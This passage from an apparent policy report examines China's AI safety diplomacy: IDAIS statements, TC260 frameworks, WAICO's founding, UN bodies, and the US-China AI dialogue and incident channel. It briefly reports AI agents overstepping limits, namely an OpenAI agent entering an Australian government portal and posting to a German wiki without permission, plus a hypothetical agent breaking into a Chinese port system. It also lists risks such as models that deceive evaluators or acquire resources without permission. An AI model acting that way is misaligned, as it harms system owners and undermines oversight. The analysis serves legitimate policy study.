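### Whether the statements influenced policy

The closest match between an IDAIS statement and a later Chinese text is a phrase about dangerous models. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists wrote that governments should have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Eleven months later, CnAISDA's founders wrote that the world should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The phrases are so similar that coincidence is not the most likely explanation.

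The shared wording does not necessarily show that the dialogue persuaded anyone. Yao signed the first text and helped to found CnAISDA, which issued the second, so he or a colleague may have reused a phrase they liked. "Proliferation" is also a standard term in arms control, and Fu, another founder, may have known it from her career in diplomacy.

The phrase has also had little effect on policy since. In July 2025 the World AI Conference issued an action plan that called for shared safety testing, exchange of threat information and a compliance system for open-source AI. Concordia AI did not list a power to stop a dangerous model among the plan's safety measures. No Chinese safety rule since then has given officials such a power over open-weight models.

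The dangers the scientists named appear in more documents than the scientists' wording does. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework, published in September 2026, describes models that acquire resources without permission, deceive their evaluators and improve themselves, all of which were on the Beijing list. The risk framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, from which DeepSeek has borrowed, also covers most of that list. If IDAIS had any influence on these texts, it probably came through people such as Zhou and Tse, who know the scientists and also write rules for Chinese developers.

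Other sources could explain the overlap. The Shanghai framework also covers manipulation of people, which was a category in OpenAI's December 2023 safety framework but is not one of the Beijing red lines, so the drafters must have drawn on other sources too. TC260 took its examples of deceptive behaviour from industry reports, so it might have included them even if the scientists had never met.

One sentence in TC260's preface resembles a warning from the Chinese scientist Zheng Nanning more than it resembles anything in the IDAIS statements. Zheng, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. At the World AI Conference that July, he warned that an AI system in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Fourteen months later, TC260 asked people to watch whether AI's speed and direction would exceed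 human foresight and control. Concordia AI reported that Zheng had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. He may have got the idea from foreign scientists, from Gao Wen's 2021 paper or from his own work, but China's leaders could have heard it from him without reading any joint statement.

The demand that AI stay under human control is even weaker evidence of influence, because an advisory body to the science ministry published a similar demand in 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting. Premier Li Qiang repeated the demand at the conference in 2025, and Xi did in 2026 (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*). The 2025 action plan cannot have come out of the Shanghai dialogue, because it appeared at that year's conference, which opened the day after the dialogue ended.

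The statements have probably helped to make catastrophic risk a respectable subject in China and given its scientists an agreed list of dangers, but there is little evidence that they changed any decision. According to Concordia AI, CAICT still ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority in late 2025, after four dialogues. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, had been more worried about misuse, warning in July 2025 that AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Two CAICT employees have since contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which treats loss of control as a priority. If CAICT raised its ranking and cited that document, this would be better evidence of influence than any phrase found so far.

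### The objection that the participants already agree

Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing dialogue, reported "remarkable agreement" about safety and the red lines (Silicon UK). A sceptic would expect this, because four scientists who were already worried about AI started the meetings and many of the same people have returned since. If the organisers invite only people who think AI might escape human control, the participants' agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese scientists in general believe, and even weaker evidence of what companies will do.

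People who build models can hold very different views, as a panel at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026 showed. *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (贾, 2026) reports that Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, wanted artificial general intelligence as soon as possible, and hoped that if it were due in a year, it would arrive tomorrow. Gao considered time the real opponent and openness the best way to beat it. Gao accepted that open models carry risks, but said that closed ones do too. Gao seems unlikely to sign a call for a ban on superintelligence.

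Defenders of the dialogues can reply that the agreement was informative even if the guests were hand-picked. Before 2023, many outsiders did not know whether any senior Chinese scientists shared Western fears about loss of control. The signatures of Yao and Fu showed that some did, and the signatories gained a text they could show to officials who had not attended. The drafting also took real work, because agreeing on five specific limits is harder than agreeing on a general worry. In Singapore the organisers included people from companies and government bodies, which partly addresses the objection.

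The reply works for scientists, but it does not solve the problem with developers. Staff from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai know best whether a proposed limit would work, and their companies would bear the cost. These staff could also improve the proposals. On the same panel in Wuzhen, Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, accepted the main safety objections to open models but doubted that restricting models according to their abilities would address them. Liu argued that developers probably underestimate what today's models can do, and that better training methods may bring out hidden abilities years after release.

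This is a serious problem for the Beijing scientists' plan to register models above a certain level of ability, since a model could be below the threshold on release and above it two years later. Liu concluded that the solution lay in laws and industry norms rather than in the model itself. It would be equally reasonable to conclude that developers should publish a model's weights only if it is well below any red line. A dialogue that included both Liu and Bengio could establish how wide that margin needs to be, even if it didn't produce a joint statement.

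## China in international organisations and summits

Joint statements by scientists are not binding, so binding international limits on AI have to come from governments. At summits and in UN bodies, China has mostly worked on an agenda that others wrote. Since 2023 it has also promoted its own programme, which led to the creation of an international organisation headquartered in Shanghai in July 2026.

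### At other countries' summits

Britain invited China to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, although some British politicians objected. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, and signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable models could lead to catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to cooperate but accepted no limits. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

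| Summit | China | United States | Main subject of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | A shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement | Signed | Work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe |
| Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Declined | Mainly access, openness and sustainability |
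| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary steps, mainly to spread the benefits of AI |

China signed the texts that were general or mostly about access, but not the one that covered specific dangers in the most detail. Four summits are too few to show why. Beijing may have been wary of thresholds. Or it may have been unwilling to endorse a process that others had already shaped, because the leaders of ten countries and the European Union had adopted a declaration without China the day before the ministers met in Seoul.

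*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University, argues that Western countries have gradually played down safety. It cites the Paris and New Delhi summits, which moved towards innovation and investment, and the renaming of the British and American safety institutes. The summits support this claim, but the new names are weaker evidence, since an institute that studies "security" can still test whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. China also had little reason to object to the summits' shift, because it had wanted to discuss development.

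### Outside the network of safety institutes

The leaders who met in Seoul without China also agreed that their safety institutes should work together. This led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members compare testing methods and jointly test models.

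China was probably left out of the network for several reasons. It had not taken part in the agreement that created the network, and it had no national institute to represent it, because CnAISDA was launched three months after the first meeting. The United States, which hosted that meeting, was also restricting China's access to advanced chips and would have been reluctant to discuss tests for weapons knowledge with Chinese officials present.

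CnAISDA's launch removed only the second of these obstacles, and only partly, because foreign governments still cannot tell which ministry backs it. The network could let China into its less sensitive work without settling that question. A common way to report test results, for example, would reveal little about how to build a weapon. Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses the British institute's software, so some methods reach China without membership. But China misses the chance to debate methods before others adopt them, and the members miss the opinions of people who test Chinese models every week.

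### At the United Nations

China has more influence at the UN, where it has a Security Council veto and many allies among developing countries. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and then a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity. Both passed by consensus, with each government supporting the other's text, but neither restricted what anyone could build.

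In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence but do not make policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss policy. It met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026 and considered the panel's preliminary findings, according to Yao and colleagues.

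The United States opposed the panel, and in February 2026 it and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against the appointment of its members in the Assembly. China and many American allies were among the 117 countries that voted in favour. The 40 experts include two Americans and two Chinese members: Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, and Song Haitao, who leads an AI research institute in Shanghai.

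Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, noted that these bodies cannot produce binding law and that no UN treaty on AI is under discussion (Magliveras, 2026). China can therefore fully support the UN's role without accepting any limit on its companies. The American vote, however, left Washington with fewer friends in a body that will help decide which dangers other governments take seriously.

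### China's own programme

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, so China arrived with a position of its own. The first paragraph of the copy that China (2025) sent to a UN commission on science and technology describes AI governance as affecting the fate of all humanity. The initiative gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, calls for AI to remain under human control and opposes exclusive groups of countries. It also supports discussion within the UN of a new international institution to govern AI.

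China released an Action Plan for Global Governance of AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own AI plan. The Chinese plan describes AI as an "international public good" (Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Concordia AI found that it includes shared safety tests and exchanges of threat information. It also has sections on computing infrastructure, data, energy and industrial uses. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation (Cao, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025).

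China's proposal changed between 2023 and 2025. The initiative had supported talks on an institution within the UN framework, where the United States and its allies would have had a say in the design, but the organisation China later founded is separate from the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nonetheless called the organisation a "natural development" of the initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

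### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he asks how people should live with thinking machines, how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the gap between countries is widening. "Security" here again translates *anquan*.

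Xi made four proposals in the body of the speech, calling for open cooperation and open-source development, for awareness of risk, for respect between civilisations, and for global governance in which the UN plays an important part. Most of what he said about danger is in the second proposal. Besides the demand for human control and the list of monitoring and warning systems that TC260 later copied, he distinguished risks inherent in AI from those that derive from it (内生和衍生风险). Near the end, he added that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control (失控).

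Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, knew of no earlier case of Xi mentioning loss of control specifically in connection with AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Arcesati took the reference to inherent risks as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves, but doubted that China's leaders worry about alignment in the sense that safety researchers do. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, used a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement. In that sense, a person who let a perfectly obedient chatbot make all their decisions would have lost control.

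Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noted that Xi made safety the second of his four points, whereas Chinese leaders used to mention it last, if at all. Lu thought that officials had seen little need to worry about extreme risks while Chinese models were far behind, and that a country seeking to lead now has to address others' fears. On this explanation, the change could have happened without officials becoming more worried themselves. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expected the speech to lead to more tests before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. By early December the main new official text on these dangers was TC260's third framework, which is voluntary.

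The third proposal raises the question of whose values AI should have, which alignment researchers also face. Xi wanted the "common values of all humanity" (全人类共同价值) to shape the values of AI. The phrase is the Party's alternative to "universal values", which it associates with Western liberalism. Xi also said that AI should not erode the distinctiveness of other cultures. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, tested that promise with the example of Taiwan, which is developing a language model based on its own government's data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Costigan could not imagine Beijing supporting the project.

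Xi's most concrete promises concerned development. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. It will also build centres for AI applications with six groups of countries, including ASEAN, the African Union and BRICS, and bring a weather-warning system called Mazu to 30 countries. If 130 countries shared the training places equally, each would get seven or eight a year. That could help a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it would not train the engineers a country needs to build its own models. Xi did not specify how many of the courses would cover safety. Training even a few dozen officials to test models before a hospital or power company adopts them would be useful and inexpensive.

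### WAICO's founding agreement

The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories were China, 12 other Asian countries, 10 African countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. No major Western democracy signed. Eight more countries joined at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, the total had reached 38 countries.

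Kenya, which helped found the network of safety institutes, also signed. Countries can therefore belong to both groups, and Kenya could pass testing methods from one to the other.

WAICO's founding agreement has been signed, but the organisation will not legally exist until three countries ratify it. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said three days later that China was the first country to ratify. Two more ratifications are needed. The table gives the agreement's main provisions, as Magliveras described them.

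| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian AI only |
| Membership | Open to all states, with the Council's approval |
| Organs | A Council, which takes the decisions and can create subsidiary bodies, and a Secretariat |
| Chair | Elected by the Council each year, with regard to a fair geographical spread |
| Decisions | By consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting; two-thirds of all members must attend |
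| Funding | Members' contributions, outside donations and income from projects |
| Withdrawal | At least one year's notice |

China has no veto in WAICO. If all 38 signatories ratify, a meeting needs 26 of them, and 18 of those could outvote the other eight, even if China were one of the eight. The rules work less well with few members. Magliveras pointed out that with only three members, a meeting would need two. If one of the two abstained, and abstentions did not count as votes, a single country could decide for the whole organisation. The low threshold lets WAICO start quickly, but its early decisions could carry little authority if few countries ratify.

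Formal equality also matters less if one member supplies most of the money. The Council will set each country's contribution on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes of members and an extra one for the least developed. The Council can also take a country's level of development into account. Companies and individuals may donate if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. For example, a Chinese cloud company could offer to pay for a programme that trains officials to use its products, and the Council would have to decide whether the gift distorted those purposes. The first budget will show how much WAICO depends on China, its host, for funding.

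### What WAICO could do for safety

One of WAICO's four purposes under Article 2 is to address AI risks together and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI, but safety has no clear place among its functions in Article 3. These include matching supply and demand between members, building capacity, coordinating governance rules and technical standards, sharing best practice and supporting open-source development. Magliveras's list of functions includes no power to test models, inspect developers or collect incident reports. WAICO is also limited to civilian AI, so its remit excludes the danger that Sun Chenghao put first, AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

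Official statements since the signing confirm the order of priorities. Xinhua named three areas of work: capacity building, practical cooperation in technology and industry, and support for the UN's role in governance. In the same report, it assured countries that membership would not bring "unnecessary constraints" on their development of AI. In November, Xinhua reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had again emphasised cooperation with developing countries and sharing the benefits of AI.

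Even with stronger powers, WAICO would be a poor place to set limits on frontier models. China is probably its only member with developers near the frontier, so a binding limit would restrict Chinese companies but not their American competitors. Beijing has no reason to propose such a limit, and the other members, many of which want cheap and capable Chinese models, have little reason to demand one.

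WAICO could do more for countries that use models made elsewhere by setting up a subsidiary body to collect reports of dangerous faults and pass them on. At present, if a hospital in Kenya finds that a Chinese open-weight model gives dangerous advice about drug doses, a hospital in Laos that has built a system on the same model may never hear of it. The body would need no power over developers, and it could also warn members about agents that break into other systems. TC260 has named WAICO as a platform for cooperation on safety, so the proposal would have some official support in China. But because many members use Chinese models, the body would mostly publicise faults in Chinese products, and Beijing's response to the proposal would be a good test of how seriously it takes WAICO's safety purpose.

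### Public good, source of influence or rival to the UN

Chinese officials present WAICO as a public good for countries that have no voice in AI. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. The complaint that these countries are excluded is reasonable. Yao and colleagues describe how countries without computing power, data or models in their own languages end up supplying data, buying products and following other people's rules. Most governments took no part when a small group in Seoul decided how safety institutes would cooperate. Costigan noted that offers to include them matter most to countries without frontier laboratories, a group that includes nearly every country.

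Schaefer described WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move developing countries onto China's AI "stack", meaning its chips, cloud services and models. According to Schaefer, Xi is betting that countries that cannot afford the best American models will prefer an institution they helped to found. Schaefer thought the offer was more attractive than China's earlier technology governance organisations, which had mostly disappointed, but wanted to see a broader range of members before judging it a success.

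Both readings often fit the same transaction. Yao and colleagues praise Malaysia for building a "sovereign" AI system, citing the company Skyvast Cloud, which runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips. A critic in Washington would call that dependence. Each view is partly right, because nobody in China can take back a model that Malaysia has downloaded, but the chips will need repairs, software and eventually replacements. Yao and colleagues write that cooperation should help countries build lasting capabilities of their own without creating new dependence, which is a fair standard. By that standard, WAICO's training would count in its favour if it taught people to compare Chinese, American and local systems, and against it if it taught them to operate only Chinese ones.

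Technical standards may be the more lasting source of influence. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a grouping of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. If 38 countries adopt the same rules for how agents identify themselves or what a safety test must include, suppliers who already follow those rules will have an advantage. A Chinese standard for agents might still be a good one, but it would be a problem if it carried over requirements on political content, which members without their own experts might not notice.

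It is unclear whether WAICO is a rival to the UN. In 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa, rejected duplication in AI governance and wanted the UN at its centre. A year later those four countries signed the agreement for WAICO, a separate organisation. Magliveras thought that newcomers would naturally try to take over a role that the UN had failed to fill, and that WAICO's rules could become a starting point for any UN text on AI. However, the agreement commits WAICO to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and the UN secretary-general would probably not have attended the ceremony if he had considered WAICO a threat.

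WAICO is more likely to work as a caucus within the UN than as a replacement for it. Its 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's members. If they agree on a position in Shanghai before a vote in New York or Geneva, China can assemble a majority more easily. American officials could object, but their government left much of this work to others when it voted against the UN panel. Tsinghua's Xiao Qian asked podcast guests whether Americans saw WAICO as a geopolitical instrument or a public good, and whether the two countries could cooperate within it (CISS's *From Shanghai to the World*, 2026). Membership is open to all states, so the United States could at least ask to observe.

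### Safety and access at the Security Council

The Security Council discussed AI in September 2026. Pakistan, which had signed the WAICO agreement two months earlier, warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Many developing countries share this concern, and China has made the same complaint about American export controls.

Some safety measures hinder attackers and defenders alike. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because criminals might misuse it, a bank in Karachi could not use the model to look for flaws in its own systems. If open-weight models reach the same level about six months later, attackers will be able to use them, and the bank may have had no time to prepare. The restriction can still be right, because an immediate release would have given attackers the same capability sooner. But companies could share the fixes that a restricted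 model produces and give access to trusted defenders from poorer countries as well as rich ones. Pakistan's warning is strongest against restrictions that include no such help. It is a weaker argument for publishing every model, since countries with few security specialists would suffer most from a wave of AI-assisted attacks.

The United States rejects any global rules for AI. At the Security Council a year earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, had dismissed all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally, and he repeated this in New Delhi in February 2026. The administration argues that international bureaucracy would slow the spread of useful technology. It also has reason to fear rules written by a majority that China helped to assemble. Trump took the same position in November, when Xi was calling for cooperation on safety.

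That position does not rule out agreements among a few countries, and Washington has supported voluntary texts such as the one in New Delhi. But WAICO has no authority over American companies, and the United States can veto any binding Security Council decision. A limit on the leading American and Chinese developers would therefore need a direct agreement between Washington and Beijing.

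## Government talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have reached three agreements about AI. In 2024 they agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warnings about incidents. None of these agreements limits what a company may build. American officials have since said that the two governments agreed to more, but Beijing has not confirmed all of those claims.

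### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The Biden administration had to press China to hold the first talks. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was unhappy about export controls and at first responded coldly to the idea. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also raised it with Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister. In Gewirtz's account, Chinese officials eventually agreed because the world expected leadership from the two most powerful countries, and because China had little to lose by talking.

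The delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans sent technical experts, who explained where they saw the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about controls on AI chips. McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. China may simply have sent diplomats because foreign ministries often run a first official meeting and it had no national AI safety institute at the time. Looser chip controls were still among Xi's main requests in September 2026, Roytburg reported.

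*AI Safety in China* credits the Geneva talks with one result, the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that a human, not an AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only the final decision. A president with eight minutes to decide could follow an AI system's recommendation to launch a counterstrike after it wrongly reported two hundred incoming missiles, and this would not break the agreement.

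McGuire considers the nuclear promise sensible but "likely a class of one". He knows of no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for about two years. After Trump took office, the United States was the reluctant side. Gewirtz recalled that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety, which ruled out talks regardless of what China wanted.

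Gewirtz attributed the change to Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. Anthropic began briefing officials about the model roughly a month before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, and the administration could no longer treat dangerous AI as a distant possibility. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, thought Beijing had reason to worry too. By the time criminals could use a Chinese model as capable as Mythos, other countries might have patched their software, leaving China with the most unprotected systems.

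The evidence for this account is mainly the timing and the opinion of an official from the previous administration. It is still plausible, because a government that had mocked the subject for a year must have had some reason to put it on a summit agenda. Mythos seems to have influenced Washington more than Beijing. Matt Sheehan, who took part in the same conversation, thought the Americans were the ones pushing to discuss the subject. Some of his contacts had found Chinese officials shaken by the model, while others had found them confident that it was just another familiar cyber problem.

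After Trump's visit of 13 to 15 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish a dialogue between their governments. The ministry gave no agenda, but Bessent said that the talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. AI Safety in China noted that Beijing had not confirmed the timetable. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had hinted at a broader agenda by saying that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

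Bessent's aim may have mattered more to the United States than to China. Sheehan suggested that Chinese officials worry less than Americans do about foreign terrorists with biological weapons, because the enemy they usually have in mind is the United States. Gewirtz disagreed and could think of no government more inclined to plan for the worst than Xi's. No one signed anything on AI in Beijing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

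### New York and Washington in September

The talks began 18 weeks later. On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade, with one sentence on AI at the end. Four days later China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

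Including AI in the trade talks has some advantages, because the two delegations meet often and the heads of the delegations can speak for their presidents. But trade negotiators are used to trading concessions, and chips come up often in these talks. McGuire had advised keeping export controls out of any dialogue on AI safety. So had Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about the coming summit for ChinaTalk.

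In New York, the Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, Roytburg reported. Officials also discussed sharing information about AI risks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Two American company heads made similar requests at the UN Security Council that week. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted countries to first make promises they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify those promises, and finally set up a global alert system.

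Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. In public, he and Trump sounded far apart on AI. Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", apparently meaning that the Department of Justice could deal with abuses under existing law. Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

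The agreement that followed was short. The White House and China's State Council published nearly identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both governments promised a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026", which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) repeated. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

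The two governments' accounts also differ on terminology, which is a reason for caution about American accounts of what Xi has accepted. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The State Council's text uses "AI" throughout. Asked to explain, Beijing said only that it respected Trump's choice of words, as the title of CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) indicates.

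### Shenzhen in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the next meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again.

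*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders met for an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit of Pacific economies. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua reported no reply from Trump on the subject.

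Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails", but added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The fullest report of the interview comes from a news aggregator, BigGo Finance. Its headline, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), describes an agreement, although Trump described a shared opinion. On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

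The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That wording would include which way a drone turns to avoid a missile. It would go far beyond the nuclear statement and contradict McGuire's view that nuclear weapons are a special case. But in the same interview, Bessent also described the agreement using the phrase "no major military operation", which might cover only the order to begin a campaign.

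Xinhua's account contains nothing about armed forces. Bessent may have been interpreting Xi's general remark about human control, or Xi may have said more in private. Relying on the agreement would be unwise until Beijing confirms it. The table compares what each side has said since May about the main points.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Agreed | Agreed |
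| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Faster work on military crisis communications | Agreed | Agreed |
| Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | The aim of the talks, according to Bessent | Xi spoke of preventing misuse in general |
| The term "super intelligence" | Agreed | Beijing "respects" it but writes "AI" |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump thought both leaders wanted them | Not in Xinhua's report |
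| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xinhua reported only that AI should stay under human control |

It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. By early December neither government seemed to have announced a session separate from the Shenzhen summit. Officials may have met quietly, or both governments may count the summit as the November dialogue.

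Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably dominate the meeting, because the two sides have not finalised their tariff cuts and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. Even so, they could use it to set a date for the next session on AI and name the offices that will run the incident channel.

### How the incident channel might work

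Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Suppose a shipping company in California uses an AI agent to book cheap slots at foreign ports. The agent finds a flaw in the booking system at Ningbo, breaks in to move the company's containers forward, and corrupts the schedule, which stops the cranes. Ningbo is also the headquarters of one of the Chinese navy's three fleets, and Chinese engineers can see that the intruder came from the United States.

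The two governments have not decided which incidents would call for a warning. Warning of every system an agent entered without permission would fill the channel with minor cases, such as the OpenAI agents' posts on a German wiki. If warnings were limited to deaths or heavy damage, the call might come after Chinese commanders had drawn their own conclusions. A better test might be whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack. Any break-in by an agent at a port, a power station or a government office would then qualify. One such break-in occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal. The American government would also have to hear about the break-in from the company, and the two governments have not said whether companies must report.

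The two governments also haven't decided who would staff the channel. The officials who negotiated it deal with trade, and neither the US Treasury nor a vice premier's office is an obvious place to handle computer intrusions overnight. The two countries' cyber emergency teams would understand the problem better but might need permission to discuss it. The military could also end up handling the case if officers at the fleet headquarters noticed it first.

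Besides a line and staff, the AI channel would need standing orders for the people at each end to answer. Kimmel recalled that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Regular test calls would also help, because a sudden failure to answer one would be a warning.

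Suppose the call goes through and the Americans say that the agent acted by accident. A government that had ordered the attack might say the same, so the Chinese would want proof. In a hypothetical example, Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack equally likely, and they expect such a call after 90 per cent of accidents and 60 per cent of attacks. The call then raises the chance of an accident only from 50 per cent to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent.

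Suppose the Americans also send the agent's activity records, and they match the records on the port's own computers. Matching records are hard to fake, so they might arrive after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks. The chance of an accident would then rise to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or about 89 per cent. The two governments have not agreed what evidence a warning must include. Both would have reasons to withhold some evidence, since the records could reveal how the American company's agents work and where the Chinese port is vulnerable.

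The last open question is how the Chinese should reply. They might promise only to confirm that the message arrived, or also to delay any retaliation for a few hours while engineers compare records. They could help the Americans by listing the affected systems, in case copies of the agent are still running on them. Without a rule for replies, the Americans could not tell whether silence meant that the Chinese were busy, did not believe them or were preparing a response.

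The victim might well make the first call. Staff at the California company may be asleep while its agent does the damage, and the Chinese could use the channel to ask whether the intruder is American and whether anyone can stop it. The channel would be useful sooner if it accepted questions as well as admissions of responsibility.

A political dispute could still close the AI channel. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. If it did the same with the AI channel, the two governments would lose it when they were most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. They could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance to keep the channel open even if they suspend other talks.

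### Whether Beijing would bargain in good faith

McGuire has doubts partly because he thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about a terrorist with a dangerous model, and so treat safety talks as a way to get technology. He also argues that China distrusts arms control and has a poor record of keeping its commitments. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders also have not lived through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. Nine months after that crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

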